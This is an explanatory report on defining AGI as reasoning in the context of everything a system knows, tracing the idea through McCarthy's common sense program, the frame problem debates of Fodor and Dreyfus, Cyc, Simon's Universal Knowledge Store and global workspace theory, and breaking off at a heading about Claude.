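# AGI as reasoning in the context of everything it knows: what this requires and how far current systems have got

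## What the definition says and what it asks of a system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability, but definitions differ on which human abilities a system has to match and how well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades earlier that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* adds that no universally accepted test exists. Charles Simon, a software developer who runs the company FutureAI, defines AGI by how a system's knowledge is connected. He said in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon of FutureAI, Brain Simulator II* (2021), "Everything an AGI knows will be in the context of everything else it knows."

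Simon means contextual understanding, which is interpreting each new thing in light of everything else one knows. People do this constantly without noticing. For example, a listener who misses a word usually works it out from the words around it, and asks if that fails. Simon's first example of a use for AGI is a speech recogniser that does both. He also expects an AGI to be able to explain what it takes in and what it does. His own software has a central store of relationships between things, the Universal Knowledge Store, which is supposed to make this possible.

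Simon's best illustration, in *The Future of AI* (2022), is a three-year-old playing with blocks. The child knows that blocks have weight, shape and colour, that they sit in three-dimensional space, and that a tower falls if it gets too high. The child also has some grasp of time and cause, and knows that a tower must be built before it can be knocked down. Each of these facts is simple, but when adding a block to a wobbling tower, the child considers weight, height and earlier collapses together, which is roughly what "in the context of everything else" means in practice. The child keeps building on the same understanding at four and later at ten. Simon thinks that growth of this kind was impossible for the AI of 2022.

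Taken literally, "everything" is too strict a requirement, because people forget things, miss the obvious, and never connect all that they know. Simon probably doesn't intend an all-or-nothing test. In AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020), he predicted that AGI would not arrive at any specific moment, and that systems with "various aspects and various levels of ability" would appear while people argued over whether any of them counted. So the definition works better as a scale than as a threshold, though Simon doesn't say where on the scale a system becomes an AGI.

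### An older version: McCarthy's common sense

The idea is much older than Simon's wording. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the advice taker at a symposium in November 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) writes that a program has common sense if it works out for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it combined with what it already knows.

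McCarthy's worked example is a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The answer is to walk to the car and drive. McCarthy writes out, in a formal language, the sixteen premises a machine would need to reach that answer. Some are plain facts, such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home). One is the general rule that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Another rule is that the man can walk between any two points inside a walkable place, and the home is walkable. A similar rule covers driving, and the county is drivable. From these premises the program deduces that he can walk from the desk to the car, which will put him at the car, and then drive, which will put him at the airport. The last deduction is a command to take the first step, walking to the car.

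Only two of the sixteen premises are specific to the situation: the man's goal and the fact that he is at his desk. McCarthy expects any machine that finds its way around as well as a person does to have the other fourteen in memory. He insists on this because a programmer could otherwise slip in the solution beforehand, and the program would then have no claim to common sense.

McCarthy and Simon both judge a system by what it does with new information given what it already has, rather than by how many separate tasks it can perform. Both use examples that look trivial to an adult. McCarthy opens by complaining that machines already do work that takes high intelligence in people, while nobody has programmed the simple verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. The stored material also looks similar, since McCarthy's "at" relates two things and Simon's list of what a mind contains includes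 relationships such as "contains", "nearer" and "louder".

McCarthy and Simon differ on where the knowledge comes from and what the system does with it. McCarthy's program gets its facts as sentences and extends them by deduction. His ultimate objective is a program that learns from experience as effectively as humans do, but he holds that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. Simon's child learns relationships by handling things, and only afterwards learns which words go with them. Simon treats even "means" as one more relationship, between a word and something the child has already encountered.

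This difference affects how one judges a system that has learned only from text. Such a system could meet McCarthy's criterion, which concerns only conclusions. Simon rules it out. He wants to equip AI with mobile sensors so that it can learn about objects, causes and time at first hand, but he adds that it may be possible to remove the sensors once the system can understand. If so, he treats the body as a source of knowledge and not as part of understanding itself. His case against text-only systems then depends on the claim that text cannot supply the same knowledge, and tests can provide evidence for or against that claim.

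### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire and "reason with general knowledge" and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military job. They did not have to be conscious or have any skill the job did not require. Hardly anyone in AI noticed, and the phrase spread later through a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing under the provisional title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends in 2002 or so to ask for a less provocative title, and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Measuring Progress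 Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel writes that he heard of it only a few years later.

Goertzel did not love the name. He points out that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and that nobody is quite clear about what "intelligence" means. He still preferred it to "strong AI", partly because the opposite term, "weak AI", seemed an insulting label for a program like the chess computer Deep Blue. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes general intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge, and to reason, in a variety of domains. Knowledge was therefore part of the idea from the start, both in Gubrud's paper and in this chapter. Simon adds the requirement that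 the knowledge form one connected whole.

### What a narrow system lacks

A narrow system does one kind of task and cannot use what it knows on others. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard case. Hassabis (2017), in *Dennis Hassabis reviews Deep Thinking*, remarks that it could not have played even noughts and crosses unless someone had completely reprogrammed it. (Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, and he was reviewing Kasparov's memoir of the match.)

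Stockfish, a newer chess program, shows why such knowledge can't be used outside chess. It uses a neural network, a web of simple computing units loosely modelled on brain cells, to judge positions while it searches for a move. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the network has an input layer of 10.5 million parameters for the position on the board, three much smaller layers, and one output, a number for how good the position is for the player about to move. Those parameters hold a great deal of knowledge about chess, but the network can only take in a chess position and return a score, so it can't use that knowledge to answer any other kind of question. The design came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Human programmers adapted it for chess, and the chess network learned from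 the evaluations of millions of positions. A person who took up chess after years of shogi would apply some of their feel for sacrifice or tempo without anyone's help.

Narrowness comes in degrees. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, so *AI as IA* (2025) ranks it as less narrow than Deep Blue, though it counts both as narrow. Combining many narrow systems does little to produce a general one. Simon says that researchers once expected enough of them to grow together into a general intelligence, but that this failed because no such program stores information in a form the others can use. Pennachin and Goertzel also say that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

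### Language models, and Simon's verdict on them

Most of the evidence on AI's progress in contextual understanding now comes from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It consists of numbers called weights. These start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions improve. Everything the model has permanently learned is in its weights. McCarthy's program would have kept "the car is at home" as a sentence on a list, where a programmer could find and correct it. In a language model, each fact is spread over many weights and each weight plays a part in many facts, so there is no such sentence to look up.

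The model also has a context window, which is the text and other input it can use while producing one answer. The window contains the user's question, any documents supplied with it and the conversation so far. This information can be new to the model, but once it drops out of the window, the model no longer has it unless surrounding software saves a note and puts it back later. For a language model, then, "everything else it knows" includes both a huge store that normally stays fixed after training and a smaller one that changes from one conversation to the next.

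Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text enters the context window as the model produces it, so each step can draw on earlier ones. A model may therefore retrieve a fact from its weights and write it down before using it.

That possibility matters because a system can know a fact and still fail to use it. Suppose a cook knows that a guest is allergic to peanuts and that satay sauce contains them. Asked about either fact, the cook answers correctly. Asked what to serve tonight, the cook says satay, because the question did not mention allergies and the cook failed to apply the two facts to it. A quiz that asks for facts one at a time would not reveal this kind of failure. McCarthy saw the same problem in his own design. He argues that the premises for the airport trip would be in memory, but writes that one still has to describe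 how the machine assembles them. He places any intelligence the program might have in the procedures that choose the premises.

In 2020 Simon said that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that year, had remarkable abilities but "no understanding". In the 2022 article he wrote that programs such as GPT-3 and IBM's Watson had no idea that words stand for physical things, and the notion that causes have effects was "completely foreign to them". He argued that purely text-based systems could not come to understand, however much data they had. He invited doubters to ask a customer service bot something off its script and watch it fail.

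Part of this was wrong when he wrote it. Many customer service bots did follow scripts, but GPT-3 computed each piece of text from its weights, so a scripted bot's failure is little evidence about GPT-3. The broader claim dates from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and concerns models much weaker than those of 2026. It needs to be tested against later evidence before it is treated as a general fact about language models.

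No test will satisfy everyone, though. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not", which is close to Simon's view. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models do have a way of mapping words onto meaning. Some of this dispute is about the word "understand". Burnell and colleagues avoid it for AGI in general by looking at what a system can accomplish, not how it does it. That seems sensible for Simon's definition too, because a system that reliably interprets new things in the light of what it knows has the ability he describes, whatever we call its inner workings.

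### Four abilities

To test for that ability, one has to divide it into parts. The four-part division that follows is this report's own, not Simon's or McCarthy's, though it overlaps with the memory, reasoning, learning and problem solving that Burnell and colleagues list among their ten faculties of general intelligence.

The man at his desk now gets a message that his car is at the garage for repairs. To understand it as a person would, he has to find the relevant knowledge in his memory. He needs to recall that his trip depended on the car, and perhaps that his neighbour drives past the airport on Thursdays. He doesn't need the colour of the car or the capital of Peru, but he can't go through his whole memory to find that out.

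He also has to combine facts that he may have learned years apart and never thought of together: the neighbour passes the airport on Thursdays, today is Thursday, and the flight leaves at noon. He has to infer from these that he should knock next door before ten, because that conclusion is not stored anywhere.

He must also learn from the message itself. It has to replace his belief that the car is at home, without changing what he knows about cars in general, and he must still remember this tomorrow morning when he reaches for the keys. Simon's three-year-old keeps learning in this way for years, which is how she develops into a ten-year-old.

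Sometimes he must also apply what he knows in an unfamiliar situation. If he were staying on an island where the only way to the airport was a boat that left with the tide, none of his routines would work. He would have to learn how things work there, partly by trying things, and use what he knew about timetables and the sea for a new purpose.

A system can do some of this and fail at the rest. A model might find both facts about the neighbour but never combine them, or it might be able to combine them but forget the message about the car by the next day. The man misses his flight either way, but the two failures need different tests and probably different fixes.

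## Explicit facts and the problem of finding the relevant ones

The man whose car is at the garage needs a handful of facts out of everything he knows, and he can't go through the rest to find them. AI researchers first ran into this difficulty while writing facts down in logic for programs like McCarthy's. Such a program has to conclude, for example, that the car will still be at home once the man has walked over to it. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that it is surprisingly hard to make a program do this. The frame problem, as their puzzle is called, was how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the much broader question of how a system can find what matters among everything it knows without examining all of it. This problem of relevance is the one that matters for contextual understanding, but the logical puzzle is the easier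 place to start.

### The frame problem in logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the puzzle with two rules, one for painting an object x in colour c and one for moving it to position p:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p

Object A is red and stands in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Obviously A is now blue and in the garden. Suppose a program has only two rules, that painting an object gives it the colour of the paint and that moving an object puts it in the new place. The program can deduce that A is in the garden and that A was blue straight after the painting, but not that A is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

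The obvious repair is to add rules about what actions don't do. Logicians call these frame axioms, and the example needs two:

- If x has colour c, it still has that colour after Move(x, p)
- If x is at position p, it is still there after Paint(x, c)

Now both conclusions follow. But a larger world needs many such rules. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. With 20 actions and 50 properties, if each action changes exactly one property, 20 rules describe the changes and another 980 describe what stays the same.

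People seem to get by with one general rule, that a thing stays as it was unless there is some reason to think it changed. This rule is usually called the common sense law of inertia, and its list of exceptions is open-ended. For example, moving a blue object doesn't change its colour, unless it is moved into a pot of paint. A sensible program would conclude that the object is still blue after a move, and drop that conclusion if told about the paint. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never takes away a conclusion, so it can't express this rule.

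Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes, roughly, the fewest changes consistent with the known facts. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a problem case for this approach, known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. In the expected story, the only change after the loading is that the man dies. But the facts also allow a story in which the only change is that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the man lives. Minimizing the number of changes gives no reason to prefer the first story.

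Later versions avoided this problem. Raymond Reiter's solution has one rule for each property, instead of one for each pair of an action and a property. For example, a thing has colour c after an action if and only if the action painted it c, or it already had colour c and the action did not paint it another colour. Fifty properties then need about fifty rules, although whoever writes them must know every action that can change each property. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", and logicians no longer worry about it.

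### The robot and the spoon

Philosophers became interested in this problem because of the indirect effects of actions. Suppose a robot making tea takes a cup out of a cupboard. It stores facts as a list of sentences, including the cup's location, the room temperature and the colour of the teapot. After taking the cup, it has to change the sentence about the cup's location but not the ones about the temperature or the teapot. If a spoon was lying in the cup, the robot also has to update the spoon's location, although it never touched the spoon.

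A simple robot could check its whole list of sentences every time it turned a motor, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have an enormous number to check. It should check only the sentences that the action might affect, so it needs a way to tell which those are.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this difficulty extended far beyond robots and tea. He made his argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and later essays, and *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) reconstructs it in detail. Fodor distinguishes systems such as vision and hearing, which are fast partly because each uses only its own limited store of information, from deciding what to believe, for which a person can use anything they know. He compares deciding what to believe to the way scientists test hypotheses, and argues that it has two properties.

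Belief formation is isotropic, meaning that the facts relevant to a belief may come from anywhere in what one knows. In Fodor's phrase, "our botany constrains our astronomy". Dietrich and Fields give examples from the history of science. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity, they thought it rivalled Darwin's theory, and its importance for evolution became obvious only later. Hardly anyone would have guessed beforehand that the structure of the solar system was relevant to the structure of the atom.

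Belief formation is also Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on all the person's other beliefs taken together. Someone who finds the kitchen floor wet might suspect a burst pipe, but to accept that, they may also have to believe that yesterday's plumber did a bad job and that the water meter is wrong. The dog knocking over its bowl would be a better explanation because they could accept it without changing any of their other beliefs.

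If belief formation is isotropic, nobody can rule out a fact as irrelevant in advance, so a program must examine everything it knows or it will sometimes miss a fact that matters. If belief formation is also Quinean, the program must judge how each candidate belief fits with all the others. Fodor concluded that we have no idea what kind of computation could do this, and he suspected that we might not find out until science was nearly finished.

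Search engines leave this problem unsolved, because their users have already decided what is relevant. Given the words "banana" and "mandolin", an engine can use its index to find the pages that contain both, out of billions, in a fraction of a second and without reading through them. Fodor's question is how a system working on some problem would come up with those two words in the first place. The man with the car in the garage has the same difficulty. Once he thinks of his neighbour, he readily remembers the Thursday drive past the airport, but the message from the garage did not mention any neighbours.

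Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, had been attacking AI for much longer. According to Physics World, he wrote "Alchemy and artificial intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1964, and he held that intelligent behaviour takes a kind of common-sense knowledge that nobody can program. His objection to programming relevance is that relevance depends on context. If the robot takes out a cup while making tea, the relevant result is that it can now pour tea into the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant result is the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood.

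A programmer might respond by writing one list of relevant facts for making tea and another for cleaning. The robot then has to recognise which situation it is in. A kettle on the counter suggests tea only if the robot has picked it out from everything else in view and the room is a kitchen rather than a shop that sells kettles. So the robot needs a wider context to recognise the first one, and a still wider one to recognise that. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. The regress stops in chess, because the facts that could matter are known from the start, but Dreyfus argued that everyday life has no fixed list of such facts.

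### Leaving most beliefs alone

In a 1987 essay, however, McDermott claimed that AI didn't have a frame problem, because working programs had a simple way of avoiding it. They used what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to update only the parts of the database that describe what an action changed and leave the rest alone. The robot with the cup updates the cup's location and the cupboard's contents. It doesn't consider spoons, because its goal has nothing to do with them.

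This is fast and usually right. It goes wrong if someone later asks for the spoon, because the robot will look in the cupboard. A careful programmer could prevent that by recording the spoon's place as "in the cup", so that its location updates whenever the cup moves. But that only handles containers. If the cup was propping up a stack of plates, the programmer would need to have anticipated that too and written a separate fix.

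Fodor objects that a robot using this strategy never knows whether it has finished revising its beliefs, so it can't safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged. He compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He also questioned the idea that most things stay the same when somebody acts. If every particle in the universe counts as a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, then switching on the fridge changes every particle. Being a fridgeon is a silly property, but logic can describe it without trouble. "Most things don't change" therefore holds only for a sensible choice of properties, and somebody has to make that choice, as the programmer did for McDermott's programs.

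McDermott's second reply was that people make mistakes too. Any beginner at chess overlooks consequences of a move that are visible on the board. Theories of bounded rationality start from this fact and hold that a reasoner with limited time and memory does well to stop early and accept some errors. On this view, a machine needs only a rule of thumb about where to look, even if the rule sometimes fails.

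Fodor replied that this assumes a boundary without explaining how to draw it. People do stop thinking at some point, usually a good one, and he wanted to know how they manage that. His demand for an explanation seems fair, but it is less persuasive as an argument that machines can't do it, because a rule of thumb can work before anyone understands why.

Dietrich and Fields reject Fodor's standard. They argue that nothing, including a brain or a computer, could be fully isotropic and Quinean. What was relevant usually becomes clear only afterwards, so to be sure of missing nothing, a reasoner would have to consider all the evidence in the universe. Updating every belief is hopeless too, because most beliefs don't exist until someone needs them. Hardly anyone has stored the belief that there are no horses on the moon, but everyone will produce it when asked. A reasoner can't check all such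 beliefs against each new fact because it would have to generate them first.

They propose replacing Fodor's ideal with a search that they call promiscuous. The system compares its problem with the obviously relevant beliefs and also with beliefs that resemble it only slightly, perhaps just in wording. Most of these extra comparisons are useless, but occasionally one reveals a connection that no fixed rule of relevance would have found. They call the proposal inchoate and report no program that uses it. Still, their criticism of the standard looks right, and it agrees with the earlier point that the "everything" in Simon's definition can't be literal. A machine that missed about as much relevant knowledge as people do would meet any reasonable version of the definition.

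### Whether the argument reaches neural networks

Fodor and Dreyfus were mainly attacking programs that store their knowledge as a list of sentences and search through it. A language model has no such list, so the picture of a robot working its way down an endless one doesn't fit. Producing a word takes the model about the same amount of calculation whether the question touches on one thing it has learned or a hundred. For text in the context window, the standard design uses a mechanism called attention, which compares each piece of text with the earlier pieces and gives some of them more influence than others, depending on what the model learned in training.

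The regress of contexts is also less of a problem here, because nobody writes rules for recognising a context. Dreyfus himself saw promise in a similar idea from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's account, past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of stable activity patterns, and a new situation tips it into one of them without any rule about relevance. Others looked for an answer in how a mind is organised, as in global workspace theory, where many specialist processes judge relevance in parallel.

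Relevance is still a problem, because a fact can be in the weights and have no effect on the answer, as with the cook who knew about the allergy and still suggested satay. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, were already sceptical that neural networks could easily handle this problem. They doubted that spreading information over many units, as networks do, would be enough to make the consequences of a change follow automatically. In a scale model of a kitchen, they do follow automatically, since moving the toy cup also moves the toy spoon inside it.

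*Machines of Meaning* (2024) claims that today's networks have their own frame problem, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". It argues that a model remains limited to its training data and can't take in new symbols bit by bit. This is a real limitation, but it has more to do with learning after training than with finding what is relevant among things already learned.

At least one study has tested this directly. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked language models to act as a city guide and gave them ten facts about the city, including that children were playing in the square, a car had broken down, an apartment building might collapse at any moment, the mimosa was in bloom, and trains were running late. A visitor wanted to go to the library. The model had to say which facts mattered for the route and which it could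 ignore, and then suggest a way. It was then told that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the late trains, which had hardly mattered at first, became important.

Oka ran the task five times on each of 13 models or variants and scored the answers on six criteria worth ten points each. Several of the commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistently scored high. The open models varied much more, but they were also far smaller, with one to four billion weights.

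This is evidence that language models can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones when the prompt contains both. It has little bearing on Fodor's problem, because a system can consider ten facts one by one, which Fodor said would be impossible with everything one knows. The evidence also comes from a single scenario, with scoring criteria that Oka designed. A harder test would leave the deciding fact out of the prompt. For example, the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner doesn't mention that the car has to be there.

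So Fodor's argument, if it is sound, shows that nobody can write down a fixed rule of relevance that always works. It doesn't show that a neural network must fail. A network learns to judge relevance from examples, and only testing can show how well it does so, including in situations unlike those examples.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 in Austin, Texas, to write down for a computer the common-sense knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Lenat, describes an effort of close to 40 years to acquire this knowledge and use it "to think, to reason, and to understand the world".

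Lenat's staff entered most of the facts by hand, in a formal language based on logic. One method was to take an ordinary sentence from a newspaper or a novel and ask what its author assumed the reader knew. The answers included "every tree is a plant" and "plants die eventually", from which Cyc could deduce that a particular tree will die. The staff then tested Cyc with questions, looked at what went wrong and added what was missing.

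In a demonstration with captioned photographs, a user asked for a picture of someone smiling, and Cyc found one with a caption about a man helping his daughter take her first step. The caption didn't mention a smile, but Cyc made the connection through stored rules: parents love their children, a first step is an achievement, people are pleased when someone they love achieves something, and pleased people tend to smile. McCarthy had asked for this kind of combination, although somebody had to enter each of those rules first.

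Cyc had to find the relevant statements in a store of millions. Lenat's team divided the store into microtheories, each of which holds the statements that belong to one subject or one set of assumptions. One microtheory can contain the statement that vampires don't exist, while another, for the novel *Dracula*, contains the statement that the Count is a vampire. The contradiction does no harm, because Cyc never uses the two together. General microtheories pass their contents down to more specific ones. To answer a question within one microtheory, Cyc searches only what that microtheory contains or inherits. It also has more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each quick at one type of problem, because a general method of deduction was far too slow.

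Microtheories narrow the search once the right ones are chosen. The choice is easy for a question about *Dracula* but harder for one such as "Will the bank be open on the day after the next full moon?", which involves astronomy, the calendar, public holidays and bank opening hours. Many everyday questions span several subjects in this way. Choosing microtheories for them is itself a judgement of relevance, which is where Dreyfus said the regress would begin.

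The work also kept growing. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. It had about a million statements by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017, roughly a hundred times the estimate, after well over a thousand person-years of work, and people were still adding to it. The counts are not strictly comparable, since many of the later statements are simple facts, not rules.

The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to let researchers ask questions about its heart and chest surgery records in ordinary language. Cyc reportedly did best in limited fields with a lot of data, where each deduction is easy but there are too many for people to make. For example, it could use records of who worked on which team and when to work out which people in a large group had probably met.

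Cyc disappointed most of the field as a route to general common sense. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called it a catastrophic failure because it always needed more knowledge and could not develop on its own. Outsiders have had trouble judging it because the company behind it published few results they could check. Many of the jobs Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including machine translation, speech understanding and information retrieval, eventually went to other systems, mostly neural networks. Lenat never gave up on Cyc. In 2023, the year he died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for combining language models, for their breadth and fluency, with a system like Cyc, for reasoning that a person can check step by step.

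That last advantage is genuine, but it doesn't make up for the facts that nobody thought to enter.

### Simon's Universal Knowledge Store

Simon also wants explicit connections between facts, but without employing people to type them in. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI*, he explains that the Universal Knowledge Store holds information as links between items. An item, which he calls a Thing, is linked to its appearance, the words for it and its other properties. If the store contains a poem as a sequence of words, retrieving it can also bring back other senses of those words and the images that go with them. Simon contends that this context is one of the bases of understanding.

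His simplest example, from the 2021 interview with AI Time Journal, is about colours. A three-year-old who has learned that red and blue are colours can name them when someone asks her about colours. The store represents these facts with two links, from "red" to "colour" and from "blue" to "colour". To answer a question about colours, the system starts at "colour" and follows the links backwards, so it doesn't need a stored list of colours. If it later learns that green is a colour, its answer will include green without any further work.

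In the newest version, according to Future AI Society's *Brain Simulator Thought*, each link joins two items and specifies the relation between them, as in Fido → is-a → dog. Items inherit properties through these links, so if dogs have four legs, Fido does too, even though nobody stored that fact. Tripper is a dog with three legs, which the system stores as an exception that overrides the four legs Tripper would otherwise inherit. This is non-monotonic reasoning on a small scale, because a new fact cancels an earlier conclusion.

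The software is also designed to generalise. *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding* (2025) describes how a component of the previous version, Brain Simulator III, might detect that Fido, Rover and Spot all have tails and attach the tail to "dog" in general. Once Rex is recorded as a dog, the system can infer that Rex has a tail. But if Fido, Rover and Spot all live in Boston, the same procedure would put every dog in Boston. The system needs a way to select the shared properties worth generalising, which is again a problem of relevance.

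Links alone don't solve the problem of finding relevant facts either. If each item links to ten others, three steps from any starting point may lead to 1,000 items, and six steps to a million. Everything is then connected to everything else, much as Simon wants, but the system still has to choose which links to follow. Simon was aware of this, and told AI Time Journal in August 2020 that the key would be to find efficient ways of searching stored situations, so that the system could recognise when its current situation resembled an earlier one.

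He was speaking about Sallie, a simulated character he used for demonstrations. AIwire's *FutureAI Launches Brain Simulator II* (2020) reports that Sallie estimated distances with two-eyed vision, learned words for things around it and learned to speak, starting with baby talk. It could also find its way through mazes by storing what Simon calls experience triples, each consisting of a situation, an action and an outcome, such as reaching the goal after turning left at a particular landmark. It learned to push objects in the same way. Pushing an object at its centre moves it, while pushing it off-centre also turns it, and after some experimenting Sallie could use this to move an object to a chosen place. By 2021 it could also recognise shapes from how their parts relate, so it could identify a "B" even when the letter was larger or tilted.

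The maze module was only a few hundred lines of code and shared much of it with the module that connects words to behaviour, which gives some support to Simon's idea that a few mechanisms can serve many purposes. But these were small demonstrations, and the accounts of them come from Simon and his company. Sallie dealt with a few kinds of objects and a few words. Programmers had written some of its abilities directly as shortcuts, and in 2021 all its input still came from simulators. A program can look through everything it has stored when its world is that small, so the demonstrations are little evidence of whether the search would still work with the millions of triples that Simon expected to need.

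The Future AI Society (2024), a non-profit that now supports the work, launched with Brain Simulator III as its main project. The page for the newest version lists testing and documentation as unfinished, and it shows no release or test results. Simon once suggested that a million stored things might be enough for actual intelligence to appear, but added that nobody knew yet. Cyc had about a million statements in 1994 and still needed people to tell it nearly everything.

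## A shared workspace as an answer to the problem of relevance

Global workspace theory, which the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, drops Fodor's assumption of a single reasoner that has to look through everything it knows. It describes a mind as many specialised processes that all run at once, each doing one kind of work, such as recognising faces, following sentences or planning routes. They share a store, the workspace. At any moment many processes have a result that could go into it, but it holds very little, so they compete. The system then broadcasts the winning result to every process. Each can respond to it, and the responses compete for the next turn. Baars devised the theory to explain consciousness, by identifying what a person is conscious of with what is in the workspace.

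The design comes from AI. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, credits Allen Newell and his co-workers with "blackboard" systems, in which separate programs with their own knowledge work together to solve problems that none could solve alone.

Suppose the man whose car is at the garage has a mind of this kind. A language process works out what the garage's message means, and the result wins and goes out to all the other processes. Most of them do nothing with it, but one that keeps track of his plans produces a new result, that he has no way to get to the airport. This result also wins and goes out, and a process that holds what he knows about his neighbour produces the Thursday drive, without anything having searched his whole memory for it.

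### Shanahan and Baars against Fodor

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, use this design to answer Fodor. They first dispute his claim that no feasible computation could draw on everything a person knows. If the task is only to find one of n stored items, a program that keeps them in a sorted tree needs about log₂ n steps, which is 20 for a million items and 30 for a billion.

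A relevant belief may also be implicit, following from several stored beliefs that don't look relevant one by one. Shanahan and Baars set this case aside, arguing that people often miss such beliefs too, and that how far anyone follows up the consequences of what they believe is a separate question from relevance. But the two questions are hard to separate in contextual understanding, since the man's conclusion that he should knock next door before ten is an implicit belief of this kind.

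Shanahan and Baars suspect that a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett misled people. In the story, a robot has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. Its designers have programmed it to ignore irrelevant consequences of its actions, but it is still in the room when the bomb goes off because it is listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, one after another. Shanahan and Baars call this design absurd. A program that takes one step at a time spends time on every irrelevant item, whereas parallel processes can all discard theirs at once.

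Their example is a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. A central reasoner would have to check whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In a workspace design, a process that responds to elephant-like shapes runs all the time, alongside the ones for faces and butterflies, and a blot with such a shape triggers it. One way they mention to program the competition for the workspace is to have each process compute how relevant its own content is at the moment and give the workspace to the process with the highest number.

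Fodor's favourite example was analogy, where the useful knowledge comes from a field that had seemed unrelated to the problem. Shanahan and Baars look at existing programs that search a memory for analogies. One of them, MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), compares every stored case with the current problem using a quick, crude test, then examines only the best candidates closely. The comparisons are independent of each other, so with enough parallel hardware a huge memory takes no longer to search than a small one. Another program, ARCS, scales less well. With n stored cases of up to m statements each, its running time on an ordinary computer can grow in proportion to n²m⁴, and Shanahan and Baars admit that it gives their argument only modest support. They prefer a third program, LISA, which searches memory in parallel but works out the analogy one statement at a time, much as a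 workspace would.

They conclude that "the spectre of the frame problem is dissolved".

### Why the right content should win

That seems too strong. Parallel processes explain how a system could consult all its knowledge quickly, and broadcasting explains how the winning result becomes available everywhere. But whether the right result wins depends on the relevance numbers, and Shanahan and Baars don't explain how a process would compute a good one.

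Scoring relevance looks easy in the inkblot example because relevance there is just resemblance. The neighbour's habits don't resemble a message from a garage, yet the process that holds them should score high if the man still has a plane to catch, and low if the airline has cancelled the flight or the neighbour is on holiday. Broadcasting helps by giving each process some of this context, one item at a time, but the process still needs a way to turn that context into a score. In ARCS, the programmers provided one by coding in advance which concepts were similar in meaning.

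The scores also have to be comparable. If the process for neighbours always produces scores that are too high, the man will think of his neighbour whenever he reads a message. Fodor's other point, that the support for a belief depends on all of a person's beliefs taken together, is even harder to fit in, because no specialist has access to all of them. A series of broadcasts might come close to taking them all into account. For example, when the workspace broadcasts the idea of a burst pipe, a process with access to the water meter reading can respond with evidence against it.

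So the theory replaces one large judgement of relevance with many small ones, which is progress if a system can learn to make the small ones well.

### Looking for a workspace in Claude

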